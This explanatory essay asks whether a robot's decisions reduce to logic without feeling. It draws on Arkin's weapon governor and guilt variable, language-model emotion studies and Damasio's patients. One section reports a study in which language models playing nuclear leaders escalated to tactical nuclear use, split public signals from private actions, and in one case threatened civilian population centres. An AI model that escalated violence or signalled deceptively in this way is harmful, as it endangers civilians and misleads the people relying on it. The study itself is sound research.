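# Can a robot's decisions be reduced to logic without feeling?

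## What it means to reduce a machine's decision to logic

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and acts on the result without a person directing each movement. Many people believe that such a machine decides by logic alone. The popular image is "the clean, cold logic of the autonomous machine", a phrase from Truthout's *On Roboethics and the Robotic Human*, an opinion essay hostile to automated weapons. On this view, a robot has no fear, anger or loyalty to distort its choice, so the choice is just a calculation over some factors. An engineer could then write down the factors and the calculation, check them fully and trust the machine accordingly.

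The philosopher James Moor offers a more careful defence in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. He argues that a chess program, though not conscious, plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. He sees no reason in principle why a robot could not decide in the same way whom to help first after a hurricane, and engineers might build it without the self-interest and temptations that people have to overcome. However, Moor does not think the ability to compute is enough to justify trusting the robot, and he wants evidence of its competence in each kind of situation.

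People who say that a robot's decision reduces to logic can mean three different things. Some mean that the decision can be described as computation, with every step an arithmetic or logical operation. Others mean that it can be explained by a short list of factors that a person can check and that predict how the decision changes when they change. Safety engineers often mean that the system can be proved to meet a stated condition on every input in a stated range, which requires someone to first write that condition down precisely as a specification. Much of the confidence in logical machines comes from establishing the first of these and assuming that the other two follow.

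### Rules, networks and language models

How far a machine's decision can be reduced to logic depends on the kind of program. In a rule-based program, people write the steps themselves, such as "if the path is blocked, stop." SHRDLU, a conversational program that Terry Winograd described in 1971, needed a complex set of handwritten rules just to process what its user typed (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Such programs can become long and tangled, but someone wrote each rule for a reason.

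A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that are learned from data. It multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this through many layers. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. During training, a computer compares each output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, over an enormous number of examples. A network can learn to recognise pedestrians this way without anyone writing a rule for what they look like.

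A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one; GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into three. Given "The cat is on the", a trained model might rate "mat" as the most likely continuation. Repeatedly adding one token and running the model again produces whole paragraphs. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of mostly human writing. According to Millière and Buckner, the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 had 70 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens.

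Learning to predict text doesn't give a model a preference for true or inoffensive text, so developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In one common method, people rank alternative answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and its scores guide further changes to the model's weights. This gives the assistant a kind of character. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, points out that developers cannot specify how the character should behave in every situation. When the instructions don't cover a situation, the model draws on what it learned about people in pretraining.

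Some of what a language model learns from its training text concerns emotion. An angry customer writes a different letter from a contented one, so a network that detects the anger will predict the letter better. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions end up affecting the performance. This argument is plausible but needs experimental support. It does explain how a model could acquire emotional patterns without any engineer intending it.

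A single robot may use a neural network to interpret camera images, a language model to interpret spoken instructions and a hand-written rule to control the brakes. "It decides by logic" may then be a fair description of how the robot brakes but a poor one of how it interprets images.

### Why "it is only code" settles little

A digital processor performs a small set of operations on binary numbers, such as adding, comparing and copying. Everything a robot does results from some sequence of these operations. The brake rule and the language model can therefore both be described as computation, and so could a program designed to act resentful. Because this description fits every digital machine, it cannot be used to distinguish trustworthy machines from dangerous ones.

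Reducing a machine's decision to logic does not by itself let us understand it. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) starts from the fact that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, researchers could inspect every weight, operation and activation, but they could not say how the network told a cat from a dog. Researchers have since explained parts of some networks, through long experimental work and not by rereading the code. The Luo Lab, a neurobiology group at Stanford, describes that work similarly, saying that the pieces and their interactions are all visible and the task is to explain what they do together in concepts that people can follow.

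People also use "It is only code" to argue that a machine cannot have a given mental capacity. Millière and Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy. A piano can be described as a collection of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. A brain can likewise be described as a collection of firing neurons. The low-level description rules out a capacity only if someone shows that a system of that kind could not have it. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) makes the same reply to the remark that language models are "just" trained to predict the next word, since by that logic humans are "just" selected to pass on their genes.

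Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a low-level explanation can replace a psychological one only if the two compete, so that accepting one means giving up the other, and the low-level one is better. Most people see no such competition in the human case, where they accept that both a person's neurons and her reasons can explain what she does. "It's just doing matrix multiplication" is also a weak explanation, because it fits any output equally well afterwards and predicts none beforehand. The arithmetic predicts the output perfectly only if someone carries out all of it, which amounts to running the machine.

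None of this is a reason to think the machine has a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that one low-level explanation plausibly does compete with a mental one. Language models learn from text full of first-person reports of experience. That may fully explain why a model can write that it is afraid, so the statement is poor evidence of fear.

The essay in Truthout denies that ethical judgement reduces to Boolean logic or to any algorithm, because wisdom depends on reflecting on a life one has lived. This objection fails against the claim that a digital robot's decisions can be described as computation, since its judgements are computations whether they are wise or foolish. The objection has more force against the claim that a few factors can explain those decisions, because there may be no short list of considerations that captures good judgement. Moor grants for the sake of argument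 that ethics has no algorithm, but answers that people manage without one, so engineers could give a robot whatever equivalent procedure people use. If he is right, the robot might judge well and its owners might still have no short explanation of its decisions.

### A delivery robot on the pavement

People have reasons beyond taste to want a short account of a machine's decision. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that understanding a domain means having a mental model of its structure that enables prediction. They add that human understanding tends towards simple principles because people have to demonstrate what they know and pass it on.

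A delivery robot has to decide whether to drive on or wait. Its makers have set a penalty of 1,000 for a collision and 2 for waiting. The robot multiplies the probability that a person is ahead by the collision penalty, and waits if the result exceeds the penalty for waiting. At a probability of 0.01 the result is 10, so the robot waits. At 0.001 it is 1, so the robot drives on. The threshold is a probability of 0.002, which is 2 divided by 1,000.

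Explanation by factors works well here because three numbers determine the decision, and anyone can work out what happens when one of them changes. If the makers raise the penalty for a collision to 10,000, the collision probability at which the robot switches from driving to waiting drops to 0.0002, so the robot that drove on at 0.001 now waits.

We can also prove from the rule what the robot will do at probabilities no one will ever test. For every probability p between 0 and 1, 1,000 × p is greater than 2 exactly when p is greater than 0.002, so the robot waits whenever p is above 0.002. Proofs about trained networks need much more complex methods, but they have the same form.

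The probability, however, comes from a learned perception system. Suppose a child is standing half hidden behind a parked van, in conditions where a person is ahead one time in a hundred, but the network outputs a probability of one in a thousand, so the robot goes. Its arithmetic is correct and the proof still holds, because the proof covers only the network's output, not whether someone is actually there.

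Somebody chose the 1,000, perhaps out of sympathy for pedestrians or fear of a lawsuit; no instrument measures it. With a penalty of 2 for waiting, it means that the makers will accept a risk of up to one in 500 to avoid one wait. People also chose which factors to include. If nobody thought of the wheelchair user whom a waiting robot forces into the road, the calculation has no term for her. The rule is transparent, but the perception and values it combines come from outside it.

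It is also possible to prove something about a robot's decisions without being able to explain them, or the reverse. If a robot chose its actions from a table of a million arbitrary entries, an engineer could check each entry and prove that none sends the robot faster than walking pace, even though no short list of considerations explains the entries. Conversely, "it stops for people" may predict a robot's conduct well for years, even though nobody can prove that it will always stop.

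### Feeling and functional emotion

The belief in cold logic also rests on the assumption that if a machine feels nothing, nothing in it works as an emotion does. A feeling is a conscious experience, such as felt fear. A functional emotion is an internal state that changes behaviour as an emotion would in a person, and it does not require feeling. None of the cases examined here establishes that a machine has feelings.

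The delivery robot shows why. Suppose that after every near miss its program multiplies all its probability estimates by five, then lets the multiplier fall back to one over the next ten minutes. At an estimate of 0.001, the robot used to go, because going had an expected cost of 1 and waiting had a cost of 2. Just after a near miss, the expected cost of going is 5, so the robot waits, and it keeps waiting at that estimate until the multiplier has fallen to two. The street and the underlying costs are the same, but the earlier near miss changes the decision, much as a shaken driver hesitates at the next few junctions. A few lines of arithmetic produce this change, and they give us no reason to think the robot feels shaken.

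Biologists draw the same distinction for practical reasons. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, treats emotions as functional states that are conceptually independent of conscious experience, because no one has clear criteria for deciding whether an octopus or a fly has experiences. His criteria for an emotion include that the state persists for a time, comes in degrees, takes priority over other behaviour, and links many kinds of trigger to many kinds of response. He writes that one would also engineer these features into an artificial system that needed something more flexible than a reflex and faster than deliberation. The robot's multiplier persists and comes in degrees. It would come closer to an emotion if a shove or a blaring horn also raised it, and if it also slowed the wheels and turned the camera to the kerb.

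Adolphs distinguishes the concept of an emotion from both the emotional state and the experience of it. He cites a patient, S.M., who had lost the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. She handled snakes and spiders without apparent fear and did not acquire conditioned fear in experiments, yet she could describe well what frightens people and how they behave when afraid. Adolphs thinks a language model would, like her, have the concept of fear without the state.

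Sofroniew and colleagues report that Claude's internal representations of emotion concepts alter what it does. They call the result functional emotions, while stressing that this implies no subjective experience. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that this term claims too much. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, but in their reading Claude's representations change its output without reorganising its processing in any such way. They say outright that a lack of conscious feeling would not disqualify a machine. The two groups disagree about how much a state must do to count as an emotion, and more experiments could narrow that disagreement. The looser standard matters more for safety, because a state that influences a machine's choices as desperation would is a hazard whether or not it also narrows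 attention.

Evidence about function and evidence about feeling cannot substitute for each other. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) notes that altering an internal state and observing the change in behaviour can reveal the state's causal role, but cannot establish subjective feeling. Indicators of experience, in turn, would not reveal how the state functions. Proof that a robot is unconscious, if it existed, would not change how the robot's internal states affect its decisions.

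### The eight cases

The eight cases test the claim where it should do well or where its failure would matter most. The weapon controller leaves emotion out by design, and the brain-injured patients show what happens to human decisions when emotional responses fail but reasoning survives. A rescue robot that calculates the consequences of its actions is a nearly pure example of explanation by factors. A neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions is the test case for proof because its specification is unusually precise, and another network is included because researchers set out to explain all of it. Two studies of language models examine whether emotion representations change what a model does and whether "emotion" is the right name for them. The last case is the reasoning that AI agents write down before they act, which resembles a list of factors but is useful as one only if it gives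 the real causes of the decision.

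## A weapon controller designed without emotions

Soldiers sometimes harm civilians because they are afraid, angry or bent on revenge. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that a weapon without these emotions might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He expects robots to behave better than people in battle, though not perfectly, and he thinks that would be enough to save civilian lives.

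Much of Arkin's argument concerns self-preservation. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. A commander can risk losing a robot, so the robot can hold its fire until the identification is more certain. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources before firing. Engineers can leave out the fear and anger that cloud a soldier's judgement. Robots also need not be subject to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin mentions it as a likely factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

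His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

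These figures support a link between anger and mistreatment, but we can't infer from them how a robot would behave in the soldiers' place. Anger is only one reason people kill civilians. Others that Arkin lists include furthering a side's strategy and eliminating people who might later take up arms. Both involve calculations that a machine without anger could in principle make, though Arkin considers such thinking alien to artificial intelligence and likely to remain so. He does not rely on the absence of emotion alone, however, and his laboratory designed a component to check every lethal action against explicit rules.

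### The ethical governor

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes an ethical governor, a component that sits between the software that proposes a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. The name comes from the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. The US Army funded the work, and the team built a prototype in a simulator.

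The governor first turns data from the sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It recomputes these statements whenever the robot's control software proposes an action. The robot may fire only if people have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the system has identified the target with sufficient certainty.

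The governor then checks the prohibitions, which programmers derive from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a force may shoot. If even one prohibition applies to the attack, the governor blocks it, however valuable the target.

An attack that breaks no prohibition still needs a positive reason. The governor checks a set of obligations, also taken from the rules of engagement, and at least one must be true. Otherwise the robot continues its mission without firing.

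Finally, the governor searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property). The amount of damage it permits depends on military necessity, a rating of how much the target matters to the mission. If no combination is proportionate, the robot does not fire.

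In one simulated test of the governor, a drone patrols an area with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside designated kill zones. It finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside one of these zones, and its control software orders an attack. One of the governor's prohibitions protects cultural property. It has two logical conditions: the system has identified the target, and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The team counted the cemetery as a landmark, so both conditions are true. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason, so that the human commander can see which rule applied.

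Under this rule, the machine's decision reduces to logic in all three senses. Every step is a computation, two factors explain why the drone held its fire, and an engineer can prove that the drone will never fire while the rule is active and both statements are on the governor's list. This is an advantage over a soldier, whose reasons for holding fire nobody can inspect in this way.

The explanation also makes it easy to see that the rule protects only the cemetery, not the mourners. If the same soldiers had been carrying the coffin along an open road inside the kill zone, this prohibition would not have applied. Another rule might have stopped the attack, but only if someone had thought to write it.

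### A variable called guilt

The governor relies on a forecast of the damage a weapon will do, and the forecast can be wrong. The team therefore added a second component, the ethical adaptor, to change the robot's behaviour after a mistake. Although they had argued for leaving emotions out, they built guilt into the adaptor because guilt attaches to a particular act and leads a person to behave differently afterwards. They suggest that a truly ethical machine may need emotions at some level. Whether ethical behaviour requires emotion is also a question for people whose emotional responses fail after a brain injury.

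The robot's guilt can rise in two ways. People can criticise its conduct, or the robot can compare the damage it expected from a strike with the damage it observes. If the observed damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor calculates an amount of guilt:

guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is the seriousness of what happened. The adaptor calculates it by multiplying each type of harm by a weight, then adding up the results and an adjustment from the operator. *θ* is a threshold chosen for the robot before the mission, and *a* is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. The team adapted the formula from a psychological model that estimates how likely a person is to feel guilty, but used it to calculate an amount instead of a probability.

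In the worked example, a drone drops a guided bomb after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a nearby building. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the threshold and the operator's adjustment are in effect zero.

| Harm | Amount | Weight | Guilt after multiplying by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
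| Civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance allowed | 1 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Building damage beyond what the target's importance allowed | 1 | 25 | 18.75 |
| **Total** | | | **57.75** |

The sum is 0.75 × (2 × 1.0 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. The two entries for excessive harm record the size of the robot's misjudgement, which the team rated as one step. The original sum also includes casualties on the robot's own side, weighted infinitely so that a single one would produce maximum guilt. None occurred, so that term is zero times infinity, which the team treats as zero although it is undefined in ordinary arithmetic.

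The maximum guilt value in this scenario is 100, but each class of weapon is disabled at its own lower limit, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest limits. At 57.75 the drone loses its guided bombs. It then attacks a second target with missiles, killing more civilians than it predicted, and its guilt value reaches the maximum. All its weapons shut down until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission. The guilt value never falls during a mission, so the robot can't regain a weapon by behaving well.

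The weights strongly affect the result, and Arkin and colleagues say they chose them arbitrarily, as placeholders for a demonstration. With these weights, the extra building damage adds more than twelve times as much guilt as the basic entry for two deaths. The scaling factor has an equally large effect. On a mission of high importance, *a* drops to 0.5 and the same strike produces 38.5 points. It would then take three such strikes to disarm the drone completely, compared with two on a mission of medium importance. People chose these numbers, as they did the delivery robot's penalties, and they also decided that the same deaths should count for less on a more important mission.

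The team denies that the robot feels guilt as a person might. The word refers only to a stored number that changes what the robot does. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) compares the mechanism to a thermostat, which cuts off the heat at a set temperature. He thinks it would be more honest to call it a "weapons disabler", because "guilt" suggests that the machine understands its responsibilities.

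Sharkey is right that the variable's name overstates what it is. It is at best a very limited functional emotion. Like guilt, it persists, comes in degrees and changes later conduct, but it can only remove weapons. A guilty person may also apologise, try to repair the harm or wonder what went wrong. Still, a device that disarms a robot after unexpected deaths could be useful whatever it is called, provided the robot learns about the deaths.

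### Telling targets apart

Like the delivery robot, the governor depends on a perception system that can be wrong, and here an error could lead to an attack on a wedding party. Arkin and colleagues assume that machines will be able to identify targets accurately, but concede that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. Arkin also lists target identification among the "daunting problems" that remain.

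Sharkey considers the assumption unjustified because the governor has no sensors of its own and depends on systems that other people have yet to build. Existing weapons could distinguish some targets, but only crudely. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches for radar signals, checks whether they belong to a friendly force and dives at the source if they don't. It can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

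Even with better sensors, a programmer would need a definition of a civilian, and Sharkey argues that the law does not supply one that a computer could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, while a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) gives examples of how much context matters in identifying a lawful target. In some places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, without taking part in any conflict. A badly wounded soldier lying alone is not a lawful target, but he may look much like a soldier lying in ambush.

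Computer vision has improved a great deal since Sharkey and Sparrow wrote, so their doubts about whether a machine can recognise a rifle are less convincing now. Their point about context still holds, because recognising a rifle is not enough to know what its owner intends to do.

Even a very accurate system can fail where civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people in a town are fighters, and that a system classifies 99% of each group correctly. It will flag 99 fighters and 99 of the 9,900 civilians, so half the people it marks as targets will be civilians. If the same system watches 1,000 ships, of which 900 are warships, it will flag 891 warships and just one civilian ship.

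Sparrow rejects the claim that machines can never tell military from civilian targets, but he thinks the difficulty depends heavily on the setting. Submarine warfare and air combat involve few civilians, and warships, tanks and aircraft have distinctive signatures, so he accepts that robots might do better than people there. It would still be difficult for them to recognise that a crew has surrendered, or that a ship is too damaged to fight. For fighting against infantry or insurgents in cities, he expects the problem of telling targets apart to remain unsolved for the foreseeable future.

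Arkin can answer that a robot only has to make fewer mistakes than a soldier. Sparrow replies that a person who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. He thinks the comparison justifies the robot only if the number of deaths is all that matters morally. If he means that the number hardly matters, he goes too far, since a civilian who survives has good reason to care about it. But the comparison needs evidence about the robot as well as the soldiers, and testing a prototype in a simulator cannot show how often a deployed robot would misidentify people in a real town.

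### What the rules leave out

Even with perfect perception, the robot would still have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Sharkey distinguishes an easy version of this problem, choosing the least harmful weapon for an attack, from a hard one, deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software to help choose weapons. In his example, better software might mean that an attack near a school kills 50 children instead of all 200. Sharkey thinks an accountable commander has to decide whether to attack, because the decision depends on experience and on many considerations that nobody can list in advance.

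The governor partly addresses the hard problem by comparing the expected damage with the importance of the target. But people have already decided how important the target is and how much damage that justifies.

Another objection is that the robot has no compassion. Arkin and colleagues admit that some people will see this as a serious defect, and say that they had too few models of compassion to work from. They argue that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion because they protect civilians, the wounded and civilian property, so a robot that strictly obeyed them would show compassion towards all of these. Sharkey answers that by this standard his refrigerator is compassionate, because it has never stopped his children from taking food.

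The refrigerator comparison is a good objection to calling the controller compassionate, but a weaker objection to its design. If a rule prevents an attack on a hospital, the patients are just as safe whether or not the robot cares about them. It is harder to say whether rules could do everything that compassion does. Sparrow argues that rules might distinguish murder from other killing but cannot capture why murder is a great evil, because that depends on its place in a wider network of moral and emotional responses. If the same is true of compassion, a list of legal protections will leave out part of what compassion does.

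Suppose a robot controlled by the governor finds an enemy soldier sitting alone with his rifle, crying over a letter. He is not wounded and has not surrendered, so the law permits an attack. If the robot's orders require it to engage enemy soldiers in the area and nobody else is nearby, the attack passes every check and the robot fires. A human soldier might let him go. Programmers could add a rule for this case, but they would have to foresee the next one too. Arkin's reply therefore works for the protections in the law, but not for mercy towards someone the law allows a soldier to kill. A system that learned from human examples might sometimes show such mercy, but it would probably lack the short explanations that make the governor attractive.

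The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, objects to the comparison with a steam engine. The engine's governor involves no clash of interests, he argues, but the operator of a military robot may want the robot to do exactly what an ethical control is supposed to prevent. Operators can override the guilt variable, for example, although they must take responsibility and submit to a review. Matthias also argues that the design treats laws and rules of engagement as if they were moral rules, and overlooks the role of conscience and dissent. A soldier can refuse an order that is wrong even though it breaks no written rule, whereas the robot's governor can block an action only on grounds that someone has given it.

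Sparrow's main objection would apply even to a robot that never misidentified a target. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that people owe their enemies a kind of respect, which requires whoever kills them to recognise them as human beings. When a robot selects the target, nobody recognises the victim in this way. Sparrow admits that the argument is weaker if the robot is only a tool a commander uses to kill, and that what counts as disrespect then depends partly on convention. He still thinks the argument is strong enough to support a ban.

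Sharkey wants a ban too. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but had not agreed on a binding treaty by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, the technology has moved beyond handwritten rules. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring how AI could help them make decisions in a crisis. He adds that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but their advice could influence the people who do.

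### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne, of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns, in scenarios that included a dispute over resources, a test of an alliance and a threat to a regime's survival. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

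On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each action but no number ranking its severity. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or a misunderstood order.

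In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. In 76%, the conflict reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the simulation's accident rule caused the other two cases by escalating a move by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

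The models wrote about these choices in measured language. In one game, GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident then turned them into all-out war. The 95% figure suggests that calm, articulate reasoning isn't enough to produce restraint.

Payne considers it possible that the models escalated because they felt no fear, since fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But he also suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writing that described tactical nuclear weapons as usable, or that the human taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks because it has rarely been tested. His experiment can't show which explanation is right because he did not compare a model that had something like fear with an otherwise identical one that lacked it. He also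 did not examine the models' internal states, and their calm prose is not evidence that nothing inside them worked like an emotion.

The result is also uncertain because no people played the same games, so we don't know how often human players would have used the weapons. People playing a game might also be bolder than real leaders, since nobody dies in it. The scenarios themselves encouraged some of the aggression. One included a warning to a model that its opportunity might not come again, and one leader's description included the word "unpredictable". The results also come from only three models, and newer ones may behave differently.

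The games count against Arkin's expectation that calculated violence against civilians would remain alien to artificial intelligence. In one, Gemini threatened to launch nuclear weapons at its opponent's population centres unless the opponent stopped its operations. This was only a threat in a game, but it was to kill civilians for strategic gain, and it did not require battlefield rage.

The games also show why a model's usual restraint is a poor substitute for a fixed prohibition. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but in scenarios with one it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its games. Payne cannot attribute the change entirely to the deadline, because the scenarios differed in other ways too. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have given a badly mistaken idea of how it would behave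 in the others. The prohibition that protected the cemetery does not depend on time or the risk of losing, so neither could have weakened it.

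## Patients who reason well and choose badly

Brain injuries allow a rough comparison between decision-makers with and without something like fear, a comparison missing from Payne's games. An injury can dull a person's emotions but spare the ability to reason, and doctors can then compare the patient's decisions before and after the injury.

The best-known case is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot. In his thirties, Elliot had a family and a good job in business. Then a tumour the size of a small orange grew under his frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Surgeons removed it along with the tissue it had damaged. The damage was worst in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the lobes.

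Elliot recovered physically but could no longer run his life. He needed prompting to get ready for work. When sorting a client's documents, he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to arrange them by date, size or relevance. His employer dismissed him. Despite friends' warnings, he put all his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. Two marriages ended in divorce.

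Standard tests put Elliot's IQ in the superior range and showed that his memory, attention, language and arithmetic were intact. He also did well on problems about social life. In one, a bank teller hands a customer too much money, and the person taking the test describes what might happen next. Elliot brought up the consequences of people's actions more often than healthy volunteers did. After producing many workable solutions in one session, he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

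Elliot could list the relevant considerations, and anyone could check that his list was sensible, but the list didn't predict what he would do. To explain a decision by its factors, we have to include how much each one counts, and Elliot's weighing seems to have gone wrong.

Damasio was slow to notice that Elliot described his misfortunes without distress. In an experiment with pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot said that subjects that once stirred strong emotions in him no longer did. Damasio's group studied twelve patients with the same type of brain damage as Elliot, and all of them had flattened emotions and made poor decisions.

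This pattern does not prove that losing emotion caused the bad decisions. The injury may have damaged something that both emotion and decision-making depend on, just as a flat battery silences a car's horn and stops the engine from starting, though the horn plays no part in starting the engine. Or the injury may have damaged two neighbouring systems at once.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, proposes that emotion does affect the decision. "Somatic" means bodily. Suppose a man once lost money to a charming business partner and felt sick about it. According to the hypothesis, his ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. When another charming person proposes a deal, the link reactivates the state. His stomach may tighten, or his brain may only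 reproduce the activity that a tight stomach would cause. Either way, the state marks the imagined deal as bad.

These markers quickly rule out some options and favour others, so the person still uses logic but has fewer options to compare. Without them, Damasio argues, all options look about equally good, and the person has to work through a huge number of possible outcomes. That takes longer and may leave out the lessons of experience.

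A marker can also influence a decision without the person noticing. It would then be a functional emotion without a feeling, so even if Damasio is right, a good decision doesn't require a conscious feeling.

### Four decks of cards

The patients passed the standard tests, so Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa needed one that would detect the patients' problem. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, one at a time. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the payoffs in advance, or that the game ends after 100 cards. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the penalties card by card, and the first ten cards of each deck work out as follows.

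| Deck | Gain on every card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | $250 loss |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $250 loss |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | $250 gain |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $250 gain |

Deck B looks excellent at first because its only penalty comes on the ninth card. A player who draws eight cards from it is $800 ahead, compared with $400 for eight cards from deck D. To do well, players have to give up decks that pay twice as much and seemed better at the start.

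Damasio reports results for 44 healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all the decks, gradually came to prefer C and D, and settled on them about halfway through. The patients kept drawing mostly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly from emotional arousal. After playing for a while, healthy players showed a larger response in the few seconds before drawing from a bad deck than before drawing from a good one. The patients showed no such response in advance, although they reacted normally when they lost money.

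Damasio interprets the early response as an alarm that steers players away from the bad decks. He acknowledges that players might instead work out which decks are bad first and then react to that knowledge. In a 1997 study, his group reported that healthy players began to choose well, and to sweat before bad choices, before they could say anything useful about the decks. If so, the sweating could not have come from conscious knowledge.

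### What the players knew

The 1997 study relied on broad questions, such as what players knew about the game. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that such questions missed much of what people knew. They gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, in which the students rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the deck they would choose if they could use only one from then on. Both groups answered after the first 20 cards and then after every ten.

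At every stage, most of the students given the detailed questionnaire could identify one of the two decks that had been best in their own experience. When they chose well, they could nearly always report facts about the decks that would justify the choice. Their answers were more reliable than their play, perhaps because they sometimes tried other decks to learn about them. Their choices can therefore be explained without an unconscious bodily signal, although the results do not prove that conscious knowledge guided those choices.

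Maia and McClelland tested no patients and did not measure skin conductance. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, repeated their experiment with skin measurements on 32 people playing for real money. Most participants knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and they did not favour the good decks before then. Skin responses before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks in that early period. They didn't differ reliably over the whole game either, so the experiment doesn't show whether a difference normally appears before or after knowledge. Earlier studies that Fernie and Tunney review have mixed results on whether the skin response is related to performance at all.

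It is also unclear what the skin response measures. In the original game, the bad decks had the largest swings between gains and losses. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks had the largest swings. People then sweated more before choosing the good decks, and still chose them more often. The response may therefore reflect how much is at stake, not whether the choice is bad. Damasio's group replied that the response could reflect a pleasant bodily state in the changed game and an unpleasant one in the original. But in that case, players would need some signal besides sweating to distinguish good decks from bad ones.

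### Why the patients kept losing

The patients may instead have failed because they learned early that decks A and B paid well and then could not break the habit. Maia and McClelland cite a study by Fellows and Farah, who reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked better at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy players. This result is hard to explain if the patients lacked a signal needed to tell good decks from bad.

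Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, answer that breaking a habit requires a "stop" signal, which they believe is itself emotional. They also point out that several patients realised which decks were bad and kept choosing them. On their account, the hypothesis was always mainly about how emotional signals, conscious or not, help people act on what they know, rather than about unconscious knowledge.

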